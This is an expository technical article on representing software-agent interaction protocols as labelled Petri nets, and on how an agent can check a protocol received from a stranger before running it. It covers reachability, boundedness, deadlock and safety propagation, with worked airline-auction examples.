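# Petri net representations of agent interaction protocols and how they are checked for safety

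## Petri nets, interaction protocols and two meanings of "safe"

A Petri net is a diagram with exact rules, used to describe systems in which several things happen at once and sometimes have to wait for one another. It is named after Carl Adam Petri, who set out the idea in a dissertation submitted at Darmstadt in 1962. *Petri Nets* (Murata, 1989), the standard tutorial on the subject, names performance evaluation and communication protocols as two areas where Petri nets have been applied successfully. An interaction protocol is a communication protocol for software agents, which are programs that act with some independence on behalf of a person or an organisation. It fixes which messages the agents may send one another, and in what order.

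### Agents from different builders

In the simplest interaction protocol, request and reply, one agent asks and the other answers. An auction has more steps, in which an auctioneer announces an item, bidders register and make offers, the auctioneer accepts some offers and rejects others, and the successful bidders pay. If one company writes all the agents, its programmers can build these rules into each of them. This doesn't work in an open system, where different organisations build the agents, often on different designs, and nobody can change the code of all of them whenever a new protocol is introduced.

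De Silva, Winikoff and Liu (2014), in *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems*, proposed that agents should send each other protocols. The design goes back to de Silva's honours thesis of November 2002. In their example, a newly built agent looking for online laptop auctions finds an auctioneer and asks it for a suitable protocol. The auctioneer sends back a bidding protocol as a Petri net. The buyer must then decide whether to follow rules that a stranger wrote, and it should decline if, for example, they have it send its credit card number before it has placed a bid. De Silva and colleagues assume that every agent already understands one generic request-reply protocol, which it can use to ask for the others, and that all agents share a message standard, a content language such as XML, and enough vocabulary to understand what they receive.

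Two message standards were in use at the time, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the agent communication language of FIPA (the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents). In both, a message carries a performative, a word for the kind of act it performs, such as "inform" or "refuse". FIPA also published whole protocols. *Representing Conversations for Scalable Overhearing* (Gutnik and Kaminka, 2011) describes FIPA's Query protocol, in which an initiator asks a question and the participant agrees or refuses. A participant that agrees then sends either the answer or notice of a failure. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (Lillis, 2012) reproduces the diagrams of twelve FIPA protocols, including the contract net, which agents use for negotiation, and the English and Dutch auctions.

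Those diagrams are in Agent UML, which is based on UML, the usual diagram language of software design. They have a column for each role and an arrow for each message. Gutnik and Kaminka remark that the notation is for human readers, and that a protocol should ideally also be in a form that a program can analyse.

An Agent UML diagram is a global protocol, which describes all the participants at once. In the laptop auction, these would be the auctioneer, the bidders and perhaps a supplier. A local protocol describes the same conversation from the side of one participant, such as a bidder. De Silva and colleagues chose local protocols for their scheme and wanted them to be complete, with enough detail to determine what an agent does at every stage. Agent UML leaves out what an agent does internally between messages, such as reading a credit card number from memory, and much of the risk lies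 in these internal actions.

### Places, transitions and tokens

A net consists of places (drawn as circles), transitions (drawn as boxes or bars) and arrows. Each arrow runs from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. Places hold tokens. A place can stand for a condition, a stage of a conversation or an unread message, and a token in it means that the condition holds, the agent has reached that stage or the message is there. A transition stands for an event. The marking is the number of tokens in each place at one moment, and it is the entire state of the net.

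Markings change by one rule, which Esparza (2019) gives in the lecture notes *Petri Nets*. A transition is enabled when each of its input places holds at least one token. An enabled transition can fire, which takes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place, so a place that is both keeps the same number of tokens. Murata's version also allows weights on the arrows, so that one firing can take several tokens from a place or add several to one, as in his example of the reaction that turns two molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen into two of water. Weights of one are enough for the conversations here.

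An enabled transition may also never fire. The rule determines only what can happen next, so a net that allows the seller to answer does not guarantee that the seller will. When two transitions are enabled and do not compete for a token, they can fire in either order, which is how a net represents activities that run side by side. De Silva and colleagues chose Petri nets over other notations partly for this reason.

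### The request-reply net

In a simple protocol, a buyer asks a seller one question. The buyer's places are b0 (about to ask), b1 (waiting for an answer) and b2 (has the answer). The seller's places are s0 (listening), s1 (has read the request) and s2 (has answered). Two more places, req and rep, hold the request and the reply in transit. The net has four transitions.

- Buyer sends: takes a token from b0, adds one to b1 and one to req.
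- Seller receives: takes a token from s0 and one from req, adds one to s1.
- Seller sends: takes a token from s1, adds one to s2 and one to rep.
- Buyer receives: takes a token from b1 and one from rep, adds one to b2.

At the start, b0 and s0 hold one token each and the other six places are empty. Only "Buyer sends" is enabled, because "Seller receives" also needs a token in req. To find every reachable marking, one fires each enabled transition, records any new marking, and repeats this from each new marking until no more appear, which happens quickly for this net.

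| Marking | Places with one token | Enabled transition |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | b0, s0 | Buyer sends |
| M1 | b1, s0, req | Seller receives |
| M2 | b1, s1 | Seller sends |
| M3 | b1, s2, rep | Buyer receives |
| M4 | b2, s2 | none |

These five are the reachable markings. They and the four firings that lead from each to the next form the reachability graph, which here is a single line.

The request-reply net is a global protocol that splits into two local ones when cut at req and rep. The buyer's half has the places b0, b1 and b2, the two message places, and the buyer's two transitions. Neither transition adds a token to rep, so on its own, with a token in b0, this half has two reachable markings, and no transition can fire in the second. Checking a local protocol therefore requires an assumption about what the other side will send, and the result depends on that assumption.

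The effect of each transition can also be written in a table of numbers called the incidence matrix. Esparza uses a row for each place and a column for each transition, and Murata does the reverse. An entry is −1 if the transition takes a token from the place, +1 if it adds one, and 0 otherwise.

| | Buyer sends | Seller receives | Seller sends | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
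| b1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| s0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| req | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| rep | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Call this matrix N, and let x = (x1, x2, x3, x4) count how often each transition has fired, in the order of the columns. Then the marking M that results is

M = M0 + N · x.

Murata calls this the state equation. With x = (1, 1, 0, 0), the buyer has sent and the seller has received. The rows for b1 and s1 each give 0 + 1 = 1, the row for req gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and b0 and s0 drop from 1 to 0, so the result is M2.

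The equation can also prove that something cannot happen. No place can hold fewer than zero tokens, and writing out that condition for all eight rows gives 1 ≥ x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3 ≥ x4 ≥ 0. Only five vectors of whole numbers satisfy this, and they give the five markings in the list. The buyer therefore cannot be finished while the seller is still listening, because a token in b2 needs x4 = 1, which forces x2 = 1, and then s0 is empty.

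For this net, the equation gives exactly the reachable markings, but for other nets it can also give markings that are unreachable. Suppose a buyer pays only on receipt of the goods and a seller ships only on receipt of the payment. The buyer's transition takes tokens from c0 and goods and adds tokens to c1 and payment; the seller's takes tokens from d0 and payment and adds tokens to d1 and goods. With one token each in c0 and d0, neither transition can ever fire. Yet x = (1, 1) solves the equation for the marking in which the exchange is complete, with tokens in c1 and d1. This happens because each transition produces the token the other needs, and the equation ignores firing order. Murata therefore treats the existence of a solution as necessary but not sufficient for reachability, so the equation can show that a marking is unreachable but cannot, in general, show that it is reachable.

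### Boundedness, liveness and deadlock

A net is k-bounded if no reachable marking puts more than k tokens in any place, and bounded if some such k exists. The request-reply net is 1-bounded. It becomes unbounded if the buyer has a fifth transition, "Buyer repeats", which takes a token from b1 and adds one to b1 and one to req, because the buyer can fire it any number of times before the seller reads anything. Esparza describes a test that decides whether a net is bounded without an endless search. It stops as soon as some marking has at least as many tokens in every place as an earlier marking on the same path, and more in at least one, because the steps between the two can then repeat forever. Here one repeat is enough, since it changes the marking from b1, s0 and one token in req to b1, s0 and two tokens in req.

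A marking is dead if it enables no transition, and a net is deadlock-free if it has no reachable dead marking. A net is live if, whatever marking it has reached, every transition can still fire at some later point. The request-reply net is neither live nor deadlock-free, since M4 is dead, but M4 is just the normal end of the conversation. A transition that moves the tokens from b2 and s2 back to b0 and s0 would make the net live, and Murata's small model of a protocol between two processes is live. For conversations that are supposed to end, it is better to check soundness, which requires them to end cleanly.

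A deadlock can be hard to spot in a drawing. Esparza takes an example from a 1996 book by Rolf Walter, in which two agents ask each other questions and each must wait for its answer before going on. In the first design both can ask at the same moment, which Esparza calls a crosstalk, and each then waits forever for the other. In the second, an agent that notices a crosstalk answers the other's question and goes back to waiting. This removes the deadlock, but an uncooperative agent can now get all its questions answered without ever answering one. The third design is fair but has a deadlock again, which Esparza leaves the reader to find. In the fourth, two agents that notice a crosstalk exchange an end-of-round signal and start again. This design is fair and deadlock-free, but if every round is a crosstalk, neither agent ever gets an answer.

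A program that lists all the reachable markings would find such deadlocks immediately if the list were short, but it is often long. Suppose the buyer in the request-reply net asks k sellers at the same time and collects all the answers in one step. While the buyer waits, each seller has not read the request, has read it, or has answered, independently of the others. The net then has 3^k + 2 reachable markings, which is 5 for one seller, 11 for two, and 59,051 for ten. Esparza states that a 1-bounded net with n places has at most 2^n markings, and gives a rule of thumb that all interesting questions about the behaviour of such nets are PSPACE-hard. In practice, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every net. Invariants, covered in a later section, are one way to prove properties of a net without listing its markings.

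### Safe

In Petri net theory, a net is called safe if it is 1-bounded, meaning that no place ever holds more than one token. Places often represent buffers, and Murata explains that in a safe net, a buffer that can hold one item will never overflow. He also notes that safeness and liveness often serve as correctness criteria for communication protocols. A protocol can thus be called "safe" in the technical literature because its net is 1-bounded.

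De Silva and colleagues use "safe" in a different sense. They worry that an agent will give away private information, or spend an unreasonable amount of resources, because it follows a protocol from somebody it should not have trusted. The request-reply net shows that neither kind of safety is evidence for the other. If the buyer's request contains a credit card number, the net has the same five markings as before, because its tokens are plain marks that carry no content. No place ever holds more than one token, so the net is safe in the technical sense, but an agent that ran it would hand its owner's card number to a stranger. If the buyer instead sends two harmless questions about the price before the seller has read the first, req holds two tokens. The net is then no longer safe in the technical sense, although the owner is not harmed. To detect the card number, a check needs some description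 of the messages and actions attached to the net, which is why de Silva and colleagues add labels.

In a third use, common across computer science, a safety property has the form "nothing bad ever happens" and a liveness property has the form "something good eventually happens". Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced both terms for concurrent programs. He later wrote that he stole them from Petri nets, where their meanings are similar but formally very different. Being 1-bounded is a safety property of a net in this sense, the bad thing being a second token in some place. Liveness of a net is not a liveness property in this sense, because a liveness property is true or false of a single run, whereas a net is live when certain continuations always remain possible, whether or not any run takes them.

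Most of the properties an owner wants from a received protocol are safety properties in this general sense, for instance that the agent never discloses its card number to a seller it has not chosen. An exception is delivery after payment. De Silva and colleagues would let an agent pay on condition that the protocol provides for delivery afterwards, but "the goods will eventually arrive" is a liveness property. It also depends on the other agent, which may say it will deliver and then fail to.

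From here on, a net is "1-safe" if no place ever holds more than one token. A protocol is "safe to adopt" if an agent can run it without taking a forbidden action, disclosing information or wasting resources. "Safety property", always written in full, has Lamport's meaning.

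## A protocol written as a labelled net: the travel assistant's auction

De Silva and colleagues developed their scheme around an auction of airline seats. They based the auction on a FIPA (2000) specification for personal travel assistants, which are agents that plan and book trips for their users. In the specification, an airline notices that a flight from Frankfurt to Dublin still has many empty seats. It offers 100 of them in a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody bids.

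The messages in the specification begin with the airline's agent informing a list of other agents about the sale. The auctioneer calls for bids on up to 20 tickets at a price of 100 and, when nobody bids, repeats the call at 90. An agent bids for 20 tickets at 90, and the auctioneer accepts. The next call is for up to 15 tickets at 85. The calls continue until no seats are left or the price reaches its minimum. The auctioneer rejects a bid if too few seats remain to fill it. At the end, it informs everyone that the auction is over.

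A travel assistant needs more than these messages to take part. FIPA assumes that the assistant has already registered with the auctioneer, and does not specify how the assistant decides whether 90 is a good price. The airline's first message includes the protocol's name, "FIPA-Auction-Dutch", but the name is useful only to an assistant already programmed to follow that protocol. In de Silva and colleagues' scheme, any other assistant asks the auctioneer for the net.

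### What the net covers

The net describes only the assistant's side of the auction. *On the Mutability of Protocols* (McGinnis, 2006) gives de Silva's reasons for using a local protocol like this one. The agent does not have to search a global protocol for its own part, and it has fewer irrelevant states to deal with. A global net for an auction with ten bidders would also describe the other nine.

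A local protocol also has drawbacks, which McGinnis and Miller (2007) describe in *Amongst First-Class Protocols*, a comparison of several ways for agents to share protocols. It can hide what the other participants do, and it works only if they have matching protocols, so that somebody receives each message that somebody else sends. They recommend local protocols for conversations between two agents, and global ones for conversations that involve more agents or a mediator. An auction seems to call for a global protocol on this advice. But each bidder in the Dutch auction exchanges messages only with the auctioneer, so for the assistant it is a conversation between two. What the assistant loses is any way to tell from its own net whether the auctioneer treats all the bidders alike. (Researchers at the University of Otago also drew a net for each role, and a later section covers their work.)

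De Silva and colleagues also put the assistant's internal processing into the net, since an assistant that has just received the protocol has nothing else to go by. Between receiving a price and sending a bid, the assistant has to compare the price with its owner's limit, decide how many seats to buy, and find whatever the auctioneer needs to identify the owner.

The net names these internal steps but does not define them. McGinnis reports that De Silva thought definitions would interfere with the agent's autonomy. Each assistant can use its own method for a step called "work out a bid", and the auctioneer never learns what the method is. The assistant must have a function that it recognises under that name, so the agents' shared vocabulary has to cover functions and stored variables as well as the contents of messages.

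### The four labels

Labels in the net represent internal steps and messages. McGinnis and Miller list four templates for these labels. The table gives each template's slots and the rule the agent follows for that kind of label when it runs the net.

| Label | Slots | Attached to | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recv | receiver, performative, sender, content | a place | When a matching message arrives, the agent adds a token to the place. |
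| Send | sender, performative, receiver, content | a transition | When the transition fires, the agent sends the message. |
| Action | label, type, act, arguments | a transition | When the transition fires, the agent performs the act. |
| Pred | a condition that is true or false | a transition | The transition can fire only while the condition is true. |

Recv and Send connect the agent to the outside world, while Action and Pred concern what it does internally. An Action has one of three types. With "execute", the agent runs the function named in the third slot on the arguments in the fourth. With "read", it fetches the value of a stored variable, and with "write", it stores a value. So Action[A1, read, seats-wanted] would have the assistant look up how many seats its owner wants, and Action[A3, write, last-price, 90] would have it note the latest price. (Both are invented examples.)

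A Pred adds a condition to the ordinary firing rule, so the transition still needs its tokens. The agent that runs the net also evaluates the condition, which is an advantage of the local view. *Debugging Multi-Agent Systems Using Design Artifacts* (Poutakidis, Padgham and Winikoff, 2002) uses nets to follow conversations from the outside, and it omits such conditions because an observer cannot see what the agents believe.

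The first slot of an Action holds a label that no other action in the net has, so that other parts of the net can refer to it. In the travel assistant example, results-of(A2) stands for whatever the action labelled A2 produced. When the transition for A2 fires, the assistant performs the action and keeps the result. When it later fires a Send transition whose content includes results-of(A2), it puts that result into the message. If A2 is a function that works out an offer, the person who writes the protocol can specify that the bid contains the offer without knowing how much it will be. The arrows must put A2 before the Send on every path, because otherwise the assistant could reach the Send without a result to put in the message.

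The tokens are still plain marks, so the value must be stored elsewhere, presumably in the agent's memory. McGinnis and Miller remark that the scheme appears to need such a stored state and that de Silva and colleagues do not discuss it. The omission matters because the marking is the whole state of an ordinary net, whereas two assistants running the same labelled net can have the same marking but different prices in memory, so different transitions can fire.

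### Where a received message goes

De Silva and colleagues attach Recv to places and the other three labels to transitions. Many other designs, including the request-reply net, treat receiving as an event. For example, the translation by Poutakidis and colleagues represents receiving as a transition that takes one token from the message's place and one from the place for the current stage.

A Recv label alone does not determine how a place fits into the flow of the conversation. Suppose the assistant's net is a chain of a transition that sends the registration, a place for the call for bids, and a transition that compares the price with the limit. If sending the registration adds a token to the place, the assistant can compare prices before any call has arrived. If only an arriving call adds a token, nothing connects the two transitions, and the assistant could compare prices, and later bid,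 without having registered.

The solution is to use two places where the chain has one.

1. Keep the Recv place as a message place, which gets a token only when a matching message arrives, and remove any arrows into it.
2. Add an unlabelled place for "waiting for this message", and redirect the removed arrows to it.
3. Let every transition that took a token from the Recv place take one from each of the two places.

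A call that arrives too early now stays in its place until the assistant has registered, and a registered assistant waits until a call arrives. The net has the form that Poutakidis and colleagues use, except that they also have places for the messages the assistant sends, because an observer sees every message arrive. In a local net, the Send label on the transition is enough.

The same form covers the other side's choices. If the auctioneer can accept or reject, the net has a message place for each reply and two transitions, either of which would take the single token from the waiting place. The message that arrives determines which transition can fire.

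### A small bidding net

The net below is a simplified illustration of the bidder's side, and it is not taken from de Silva and colleagues. The places c0 to c7 are the stages of the conversation, and c6 and c7 are final. Two places have Recv labels:

- m1 has the label Recv[assistant, call-for-bids, auctioneer, price].
- m2 has the label Recv[assistant, result, auctioneer, outcome]. To keep the net small, it takes acceptances and rejections alike.

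| Transition | Label | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Send[assistant, register, auctioneer, flight] | c0 | c1 |
| t2 | Pred[price within limit] | c1, m1 | c2 |
| t3 | Pred[price too high] | c1, m1 | c6 |
| t4 | Action[A4, read, card-number] | c2 | c3 |
| t5 | Action[A5, read, bidder-number] | c2 | c4 |
| t6 | Send[assistant, bid, auctioneer, price and results-of(A4)] | c3 | c5 |
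| t7 | Send[assistant, bid, auctioneer, price and results-of(A5)] | c4 | c5 |
| t8 | none (receives the result) | c5, m2 | c7 |

Transition t8 has no label because the Recv label is on m2. The assistant can identify its owner to the auctioneer by credit card number (t4 and t6) or by a bidder number in its memory (t5 and t7).

Suppose that the owner's limit is 110 and that the auctioneer makes one call, at 100. At the start, c0 holds the only token.

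| Event | Places with one token afterwards |
|---|---|
| t1 fires and the assistant registers | c1 |
| The call at 100 arrives | c1, m1 |
| t2 fires, since 100 is within the limit | c2 |
| t5 fires and the assistant reads its bidder number | c4 |
| t7 fires and the assistant sends the bid | c5 |
| The result arrives | c5, m2 |
| t8 fires and the conversation ends | c7 |

Five of these seven events are firings. The other two are arrivals from the auctioneer, which no transition in the assistant's net can cause.

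The run contains two kinds of choice. With tokens in c1 and m1, both t2 and t3 have the tokens they need, and the price determines which one fires. Exactly one of their conditions should hold for any price. If the conditions were "below 110" and "above 110", a price of exactly 110 would leave the assistant stuck. With a token in c2, both t4 and t5 can fire, and neither has a condition, so the assistant is free to pick either. Its owner's card number goes to the auctioneer only if it picks t4. The safety check in the next section determines whether an agent can rely on such a harmless alternative.

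This net would work badly in the airline's auction. An assistant with a limit of 95 would hear the call at 100, fire t3 and leave, although the next call is at 90. Changing one arrow, so that t3 adds its token to c1 instead of c6, makes the assistant ignore a price that is too high and wait for the next call. The net would also need a message place for the announcement that the auction is over, since otherwise the assistant could wait forever. The two versions use the same messages with the same contents, so an agent that had only a list of message types could not tell them apart.

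### What the scheme takes for granted

The scheme assumes that agents share a message standard and a vocabulary, or ontology, and the second assumption is hard to meet. In an earlier scene of the FIPA specification, the assistant asks a broker about trips from Frankfurt. The broker refuses because there are two cities of that name, on the Main and on the Oder, and the assistant repeats the question with the full name. The broker noticed that ambiguity, but a similar one in the auction could go unnoticed, because the messages give the cost of a ticket as 100 without a currency. An assistant that compared this with a limit in another currency would evaluate its Pred without any error and could still overpay.

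The agents also need a common language for the conditions in Pred labels. According to McGinnis and Miller, De Silva and colleagues do not discuss this language, but their examples suggest it is some form of propositional logic. McGinnis and Miller think any language with true-or-false expressions would work. This makes the scheme flexible, but people who build agents separately would still have to agree on a language.

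De Silva and colleagues did not build a full implementation. McGinnis adds that the nets have no machine-readable format, so somebody would have to translate them into one before agents could exchange them. The evidence that agents unfamiliar with each other could cooperate in this way is therefore a set of worked examples, and nobody had tried it with independently built agents.

### Protocols sent with every message

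Other researchers had the same aim in the 2000s. McGinnis and Miller use the term "first-class protocol" for a protocol that agents can store, pass on, inspect, run and combine with others while they are running. They compare the labelled nets with several alternatives, of which the closest is the Lightweight Coordination Calculus (LCC). David Robertson developed it, and McGinnis built on it in his thesis at the University of Edinburgh. An LCC protocol is a text with one clause for each role. A clause lists the messages that an agent in that role sends (⇒) and receives (⇐), joined by "then" for sequence and "or" for choice. A condition after the sign ← must hold before the agent takes the step. The bidding net would look roughly like this:

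```
agent(bidder, B) ::=
  register ⇒ agent(auctioneer, A) then
  call(P) ⇐ agent(auctioneer, A) then
  ( no op ← too_high(P)
    or
    ( ( bid(P, C) ⇒ agent(auctioneer, A) ← within_limit(P) and card(C)
        or
        bid(P, N) ⇒ agent(auctioneer, A) ← within_limit(P) and number(N) )
      then result(R) ⇐ agent(auctioneer, A) ) )
```

Here P is the price, C the card number, N the bidder number and R the result, and "no op" means the agent does nothing. The net has a separate step for reading the card number. Here that step is replaced by a condition, card(C), which the agent must satisfy from its own knowledge before it can send the bid.

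LCC differs from the labelled nets mainly in who keeps track of the conversation. An assistant with a net receives it once and then updates the marking itself. In LCC, every message includes the whole protocol, with the clauses for all the roles, a record of the steps taken so far, and a list of facts that all participants know. The recipient finds the clause for its role, marks the steps it has completed, and sends everything back with its next message, so it needs no memory of its own. It can also read what the auctioneer is supposed to do, which makes up for the main drawback of a local protocol. McGinnis and Miller count the extra traffic as a disadvantage and note that the method is awkward if the participants should have different information, as bidders usually should. LCC also handles parallel activities poorly. McGinnis did not implement its operator for them, because an agent might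 get back two different records of the same conversation and be unable to reconcile them. MAP, a variant of LCC, avoids the problem by distributing the protocol only when necessary, for example at the start, and keeping no shared record. McGinnis says his thesis ignores whether an agent should trust a protocol it receives, and he suggests that de Silva's work could fill the gap.

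## Checking a received protocol before running it

An assistant that asks an auctioneer for a protocol receives a net that it has no reason to trust. The step in the bidding net that reads the owner's card number may be there so the airline can take payment, or so somebody can collect card numbers. In De Silva and colleagues' approach, the agent examines the net before running it. It marks steps that it cannot or should not carry out as "unsafe", then works out whether it can complete the conversation without them. If it can, it runs the net and avoids those steps. Otherwise it rejects the protocol.

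### Finding the bad steps

The agent first checks the net's syntax and semantics. For example, the net must begin with a place, and an Action must not name a function that does not exist. The travel assistant's net calls a function named Makechoice(), so an assistant without that function would mark the transition unsafe. Here "unsafe" covers honest mistakes as well as threats. That seems reasonable, since the agent must avoid the transition in either case, and a mistake on a side branch need not make the rest of the net useless.

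Next, the agent looks for loops that would cause trouble when it runs the net. The published paper leaves the details to de Silva's thesis, so it is unclear which loops count, but not all of them can. In the version of the bidding net that lets the assistant wait for a lower price, t3 returns its token to c1. The assistant may go round this loop many times without harm, because each round uses up one call from the auctioneer. But if a transition moved the token from c5 back to c2 without waiting for a message, the net would let the assistant send bids without limit.

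After checking the loops, the agent checks privacy. An Action can run any function and read or change any variable in the shared vocabulary, and a stranger chose the Actions. Each agent therefore keeps an access list of which other agents may read, write or execute each variable and function. If the owner lets the airline have the bidder number but not the card number, the assistant marks t4 unsafe but not t5.

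Access lists are easy to apply because they deal with one Action at a time, but permission to execute a function doesn't restrict what it returns. In the travel assistant's net, the result of Makechoice() goes to the auctioneer in a bid. If one assistant's version of the function returned the owner's maximum price along with the number of seats, an access list would not prevent the disclosure. To catch it, the assistant would have to follow the value from the Action that produces it to the Send that discloses it, as a later section explains.

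Fixed permissions are also too rigid for a card number, which its owner wants to keep private except when making a purchase. For such cases, de Silva and colleagues propose Action Templates, which name an action and the conditions that must surround it. In their example, Pay means letting another agent read the card number. WantToBuyItem is a past precondition of Pay, so it must hold by the time the agent pays. Delivery can be a future precondition, which does not hold yet but which the protocol must provide for later. It can also be a past precondition, if the customer pays after the goods arrive. The agent maps the template onto a group of actions in the net and marks the group unsafe unless the net reflects every precondition.

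De Silva and colleagues left a more precise description of templates to future work, and the bidding net shows why it is needed. Suppose t4 is the Pay action. Transition t2 could count as WantToBuyItem, since the assistant fires it when it finds that the price is within the owner's limit, and every path to t4 goes through it. But nothing in the net could count as Delivery, because the conversation ends when the result of the bid arrives, so t4 is unsafe.

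Suppose the auctioneer adds a message place for the tickets, which the assistant reaches only if its bid succeeds. Then some paths from t4 lead to a delivery, but those on which the auctioneer rejects the bid do not. If the check requires only one path to lead to a delivery, t4 passes, and the assistant hands over the card number with every losing bid. If all paths must lead to a delivery, t4 stays unsafe, and the assistant needs a protocol in which it pays after the auctioneer accepts. The paper's wording, that an item paid for "will indeed be delivered", suggests that all paths must lead to one.

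### Spreading the marks

An unsafe step rules out a protocol only if the agent cannot avoid it. De Silva and colleagues check this with safety propagation. A node is marked unsafe if running it leads to an unsafe node, and unusable if nodes already marked unsafe or unusable prevent the agent from reaching it. The paper describes this only in prose, so the exact rules below are a reconstruction.

| Node | New mark | Condition |
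|---|---|---|
| Transition | unsafe | At least one of its output places is unsafe. |
| Place, not final | unsafe | Every transition that takes a token from it is unsafe or unusable. |
| Transition | unusable | At least one of its input places is unsafe or unusable. |
| Place, not initial | unusable | Every transition that adds a token to it is unsafe or unusable. |

The two rules for places apply to the stages of the conversation (c0 to c7 in the bidding net) but not to message places such as m1, which fill from outside. The agent rejects the net if its initial place ends up with a mark, or if all its final places do.

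The agent starts from the nodes it has marked directly and applies the rules until it reaches a fixed point, where a full pass over the net adds no mark. The process always stops because the agent only adds marks and the net has finitely many nodes. The order in which the agent applies the rules does not affect the final marks, since a new mark never makes a rule inapplicable. The agent needs to recheck a node only when one of its neighbours receives a mark, so the work grows with the number of arrows, whereas the number of markings can grow exponentially.

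Suppose the access list forbids t4 in the bidding net. Only t4 adds a token to c3, so c3 becomes unusable, and so does t6, which needs a token from c3. No other place or transition becomes unusable. A token in c2 can still leave through t5, and c5 still receives one from t7. The assistant accepts the net and will identify its owner by bidder number.

Without t5, c4 and t7, the only way out of c2 is t4, so c2 becomes unsafe, and so does t2, which leads there. Further on, c3, t6, c5, t8 and c7 become unusable. That leaves c0, t1, c1, t3 and c6. Since c6 is a final place without a mark, the assistant still accepts the net, although all it can do is register, hear a price and leave, which is no use to an owner who wants tickets. A simple improvement would be to have the owner name the final places that count as success, and to reject a net in which all of those have marks.

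Rules that look only at neighbouring nodes can also go wrong in a loop. In a variant of the same reduced net, t3 returns its token to c1, so c7 is the only final place, and a new transition t9 lets the auctioneer ask for a bid again by moving the token from c5 back to c3. From the start, the assistant can still reach c3 only through t4. But t9 now also adds a token to c3, so the rules mark c3 only if they mark t9. That requires a mark on c5, which requires one on t6, which requires one on c3. None of them gets a mark, c7 stays unmarked, and the assistant accepts a protocol in which it can only listen to prices. By the paper's definition, c3 is unusable, since the assistant cannot reach it. The assistant can avoid this error by walking forward from c0 through the unmarked transitions and marking everything it does not reach.

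### A branch that can never fire

Even a forward walk can be too optimistic, because it checks the input places of a transition one at a time. Suppose the original net, in which t3 leads to c6, has an extra place d. Firing t3 now adds a token to d as well as to c6, and t5 needs a token from d as well as from c2. With t4 forbidden, propagation marks c3 and t6 as before. The assistant can reach c2 and can reach d, so t5 appears to be available and the assistant accepts the net.

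But t5 can never fire. The place c1 holds one token, and t2 and t3 both need it. If t2 fires, the token goes to c2 and d stays empty. If t3 fires, d gets a token and c2 stays empty. Listing the markings shows this. If the auctioneer makes one call after the registration, an assistant that avoids t4 can reach only five markings, with tokens in c0; c1; c1 and m1; c2; and c6 and d. None of them has tokens in both c2 and d, which t5 needs. Listing markings takes a lot of computation for large nets, as the next sections discuss, and propagation avoids this by ignoring which tokens can be present together.

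A hostile author who knows the rules could add such a branch to make a protocol look avoidable when it isn't. The damage is limited because the agent still refuses to fire t4 when it runs the net, so an assistant that accepts this protocol gets stuck in c2 without disclosing its card number. In general, mistakes in propagation cause agents to get stuck, while mistakes in the access lists and templates cause disclosures. But getting stuck can also cost money. If the same flaw lay between the payment and the tickets, the assistant would pay and then be unable to collect the tickets.

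### Choices that belong to the partner

In the original net, the assistant can choose t5 instead of t4. Suppose the auctioneer decides, by sending a message that asks for either a card number or a bidder number. Both transitions still need a token from c2, but t4 now also needs one from the message place for card requests, and t5 needs one from the message place for number requests. Propagation gives the same result as before, since t5 still leads out of c2. But if the auctioneer asks for the card number, only t4 can fire, and an assistant that refuses to fire it is stuck. The check therefore has to confirm that every branch is harmless, unless the assistant makes the choice, in which case one harmless branch is enough.

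Control theory has a well-developed version of this distinction. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, consider systems, such as factories and communication networks, that change state through separate events. A supervisor can prevent controllable events but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. It decides which events to allow next based on the events so far, and it must always allow the uncontrollable ones.

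Let L be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, and K the set of sequences its designer wants. Write K̄ for the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, and Σu for the set of uncontrollable events. Then K is controllable if

K̄ Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

A set K of wanted sequences is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow the beginning of a sequence in K, the result is also the beginning of a sequence in K. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every K has a largest controllable subset, which may be empty. They also require the supervised system to be nonblocking, meaning that it can always complete its task.

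One example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never meet, and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. A supervisor can shut every door except one, which lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. Once the cat has left room 2, the solution keeps the mouse in room 4. If the mouse entered room 3 while the cat was in room 1, the supervisor could not keep the cat out, so it has to shut the mouse's door beforehand.

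The assistant can reason in the same way. It controls its own Send and Action transitions but not the arrival of messages. If a request for the card arrives when the token is in c2, the assistant is stuck. It cannot prevent the request, so it must keep the token out of c2 by not firing t2. During propagation, a place whose outgoing transitions depend on the partner's messages becomes unsafe as soon as one of those transitions has a mark.

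Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, describe the largest controllable part of K as the largest fixed point of a monotone operator, and compute it by applying the operator repeatedly to K. This is closely related to propagation, but it shrinks the set of permitted behaviours, while propagation enlarges the set of forbidden nodes. If the system has m states and the specification n, the calculation takes at most mn rounds. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so the exact method can require as much computation as listing markings.

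### Conditions as free choices

Under the corrected rule, the result depends on whether the assistant may choose freely at c1, where it either goes on to bid (t2) or leaves (t3). Changing the net so that the auctioneer chooses between t4 and t5 makes t2 unsafe. If the assistant may choose freely at c1, it can leave through t3, and the net is acceptable, though useless for buying tickets. But t2 and t3 have Pred labels, so the choice depends on the price. With a limit of 110 and a call at 100, the condition on t3 is false, so the assistant can neither bid safely nor leave. If c1 counts as the auctioneer's choice, c1, t1 and c0 all become unsafe, and the assistant rejects the net.

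Safety propagation uses only the arrows, so it treats t2 and t3 as free choices. It ignores the conditions because the assistant does not know the price when it checks the net, and because the scheme does not fix a language for them. Checking a net together with its data is also undecidable in general, as de Leoni, Felli and Montali (2018) point out in *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models*. No program can give the right answer for every such net, because a net that can update its variables by arithmetic can imitate any computation.

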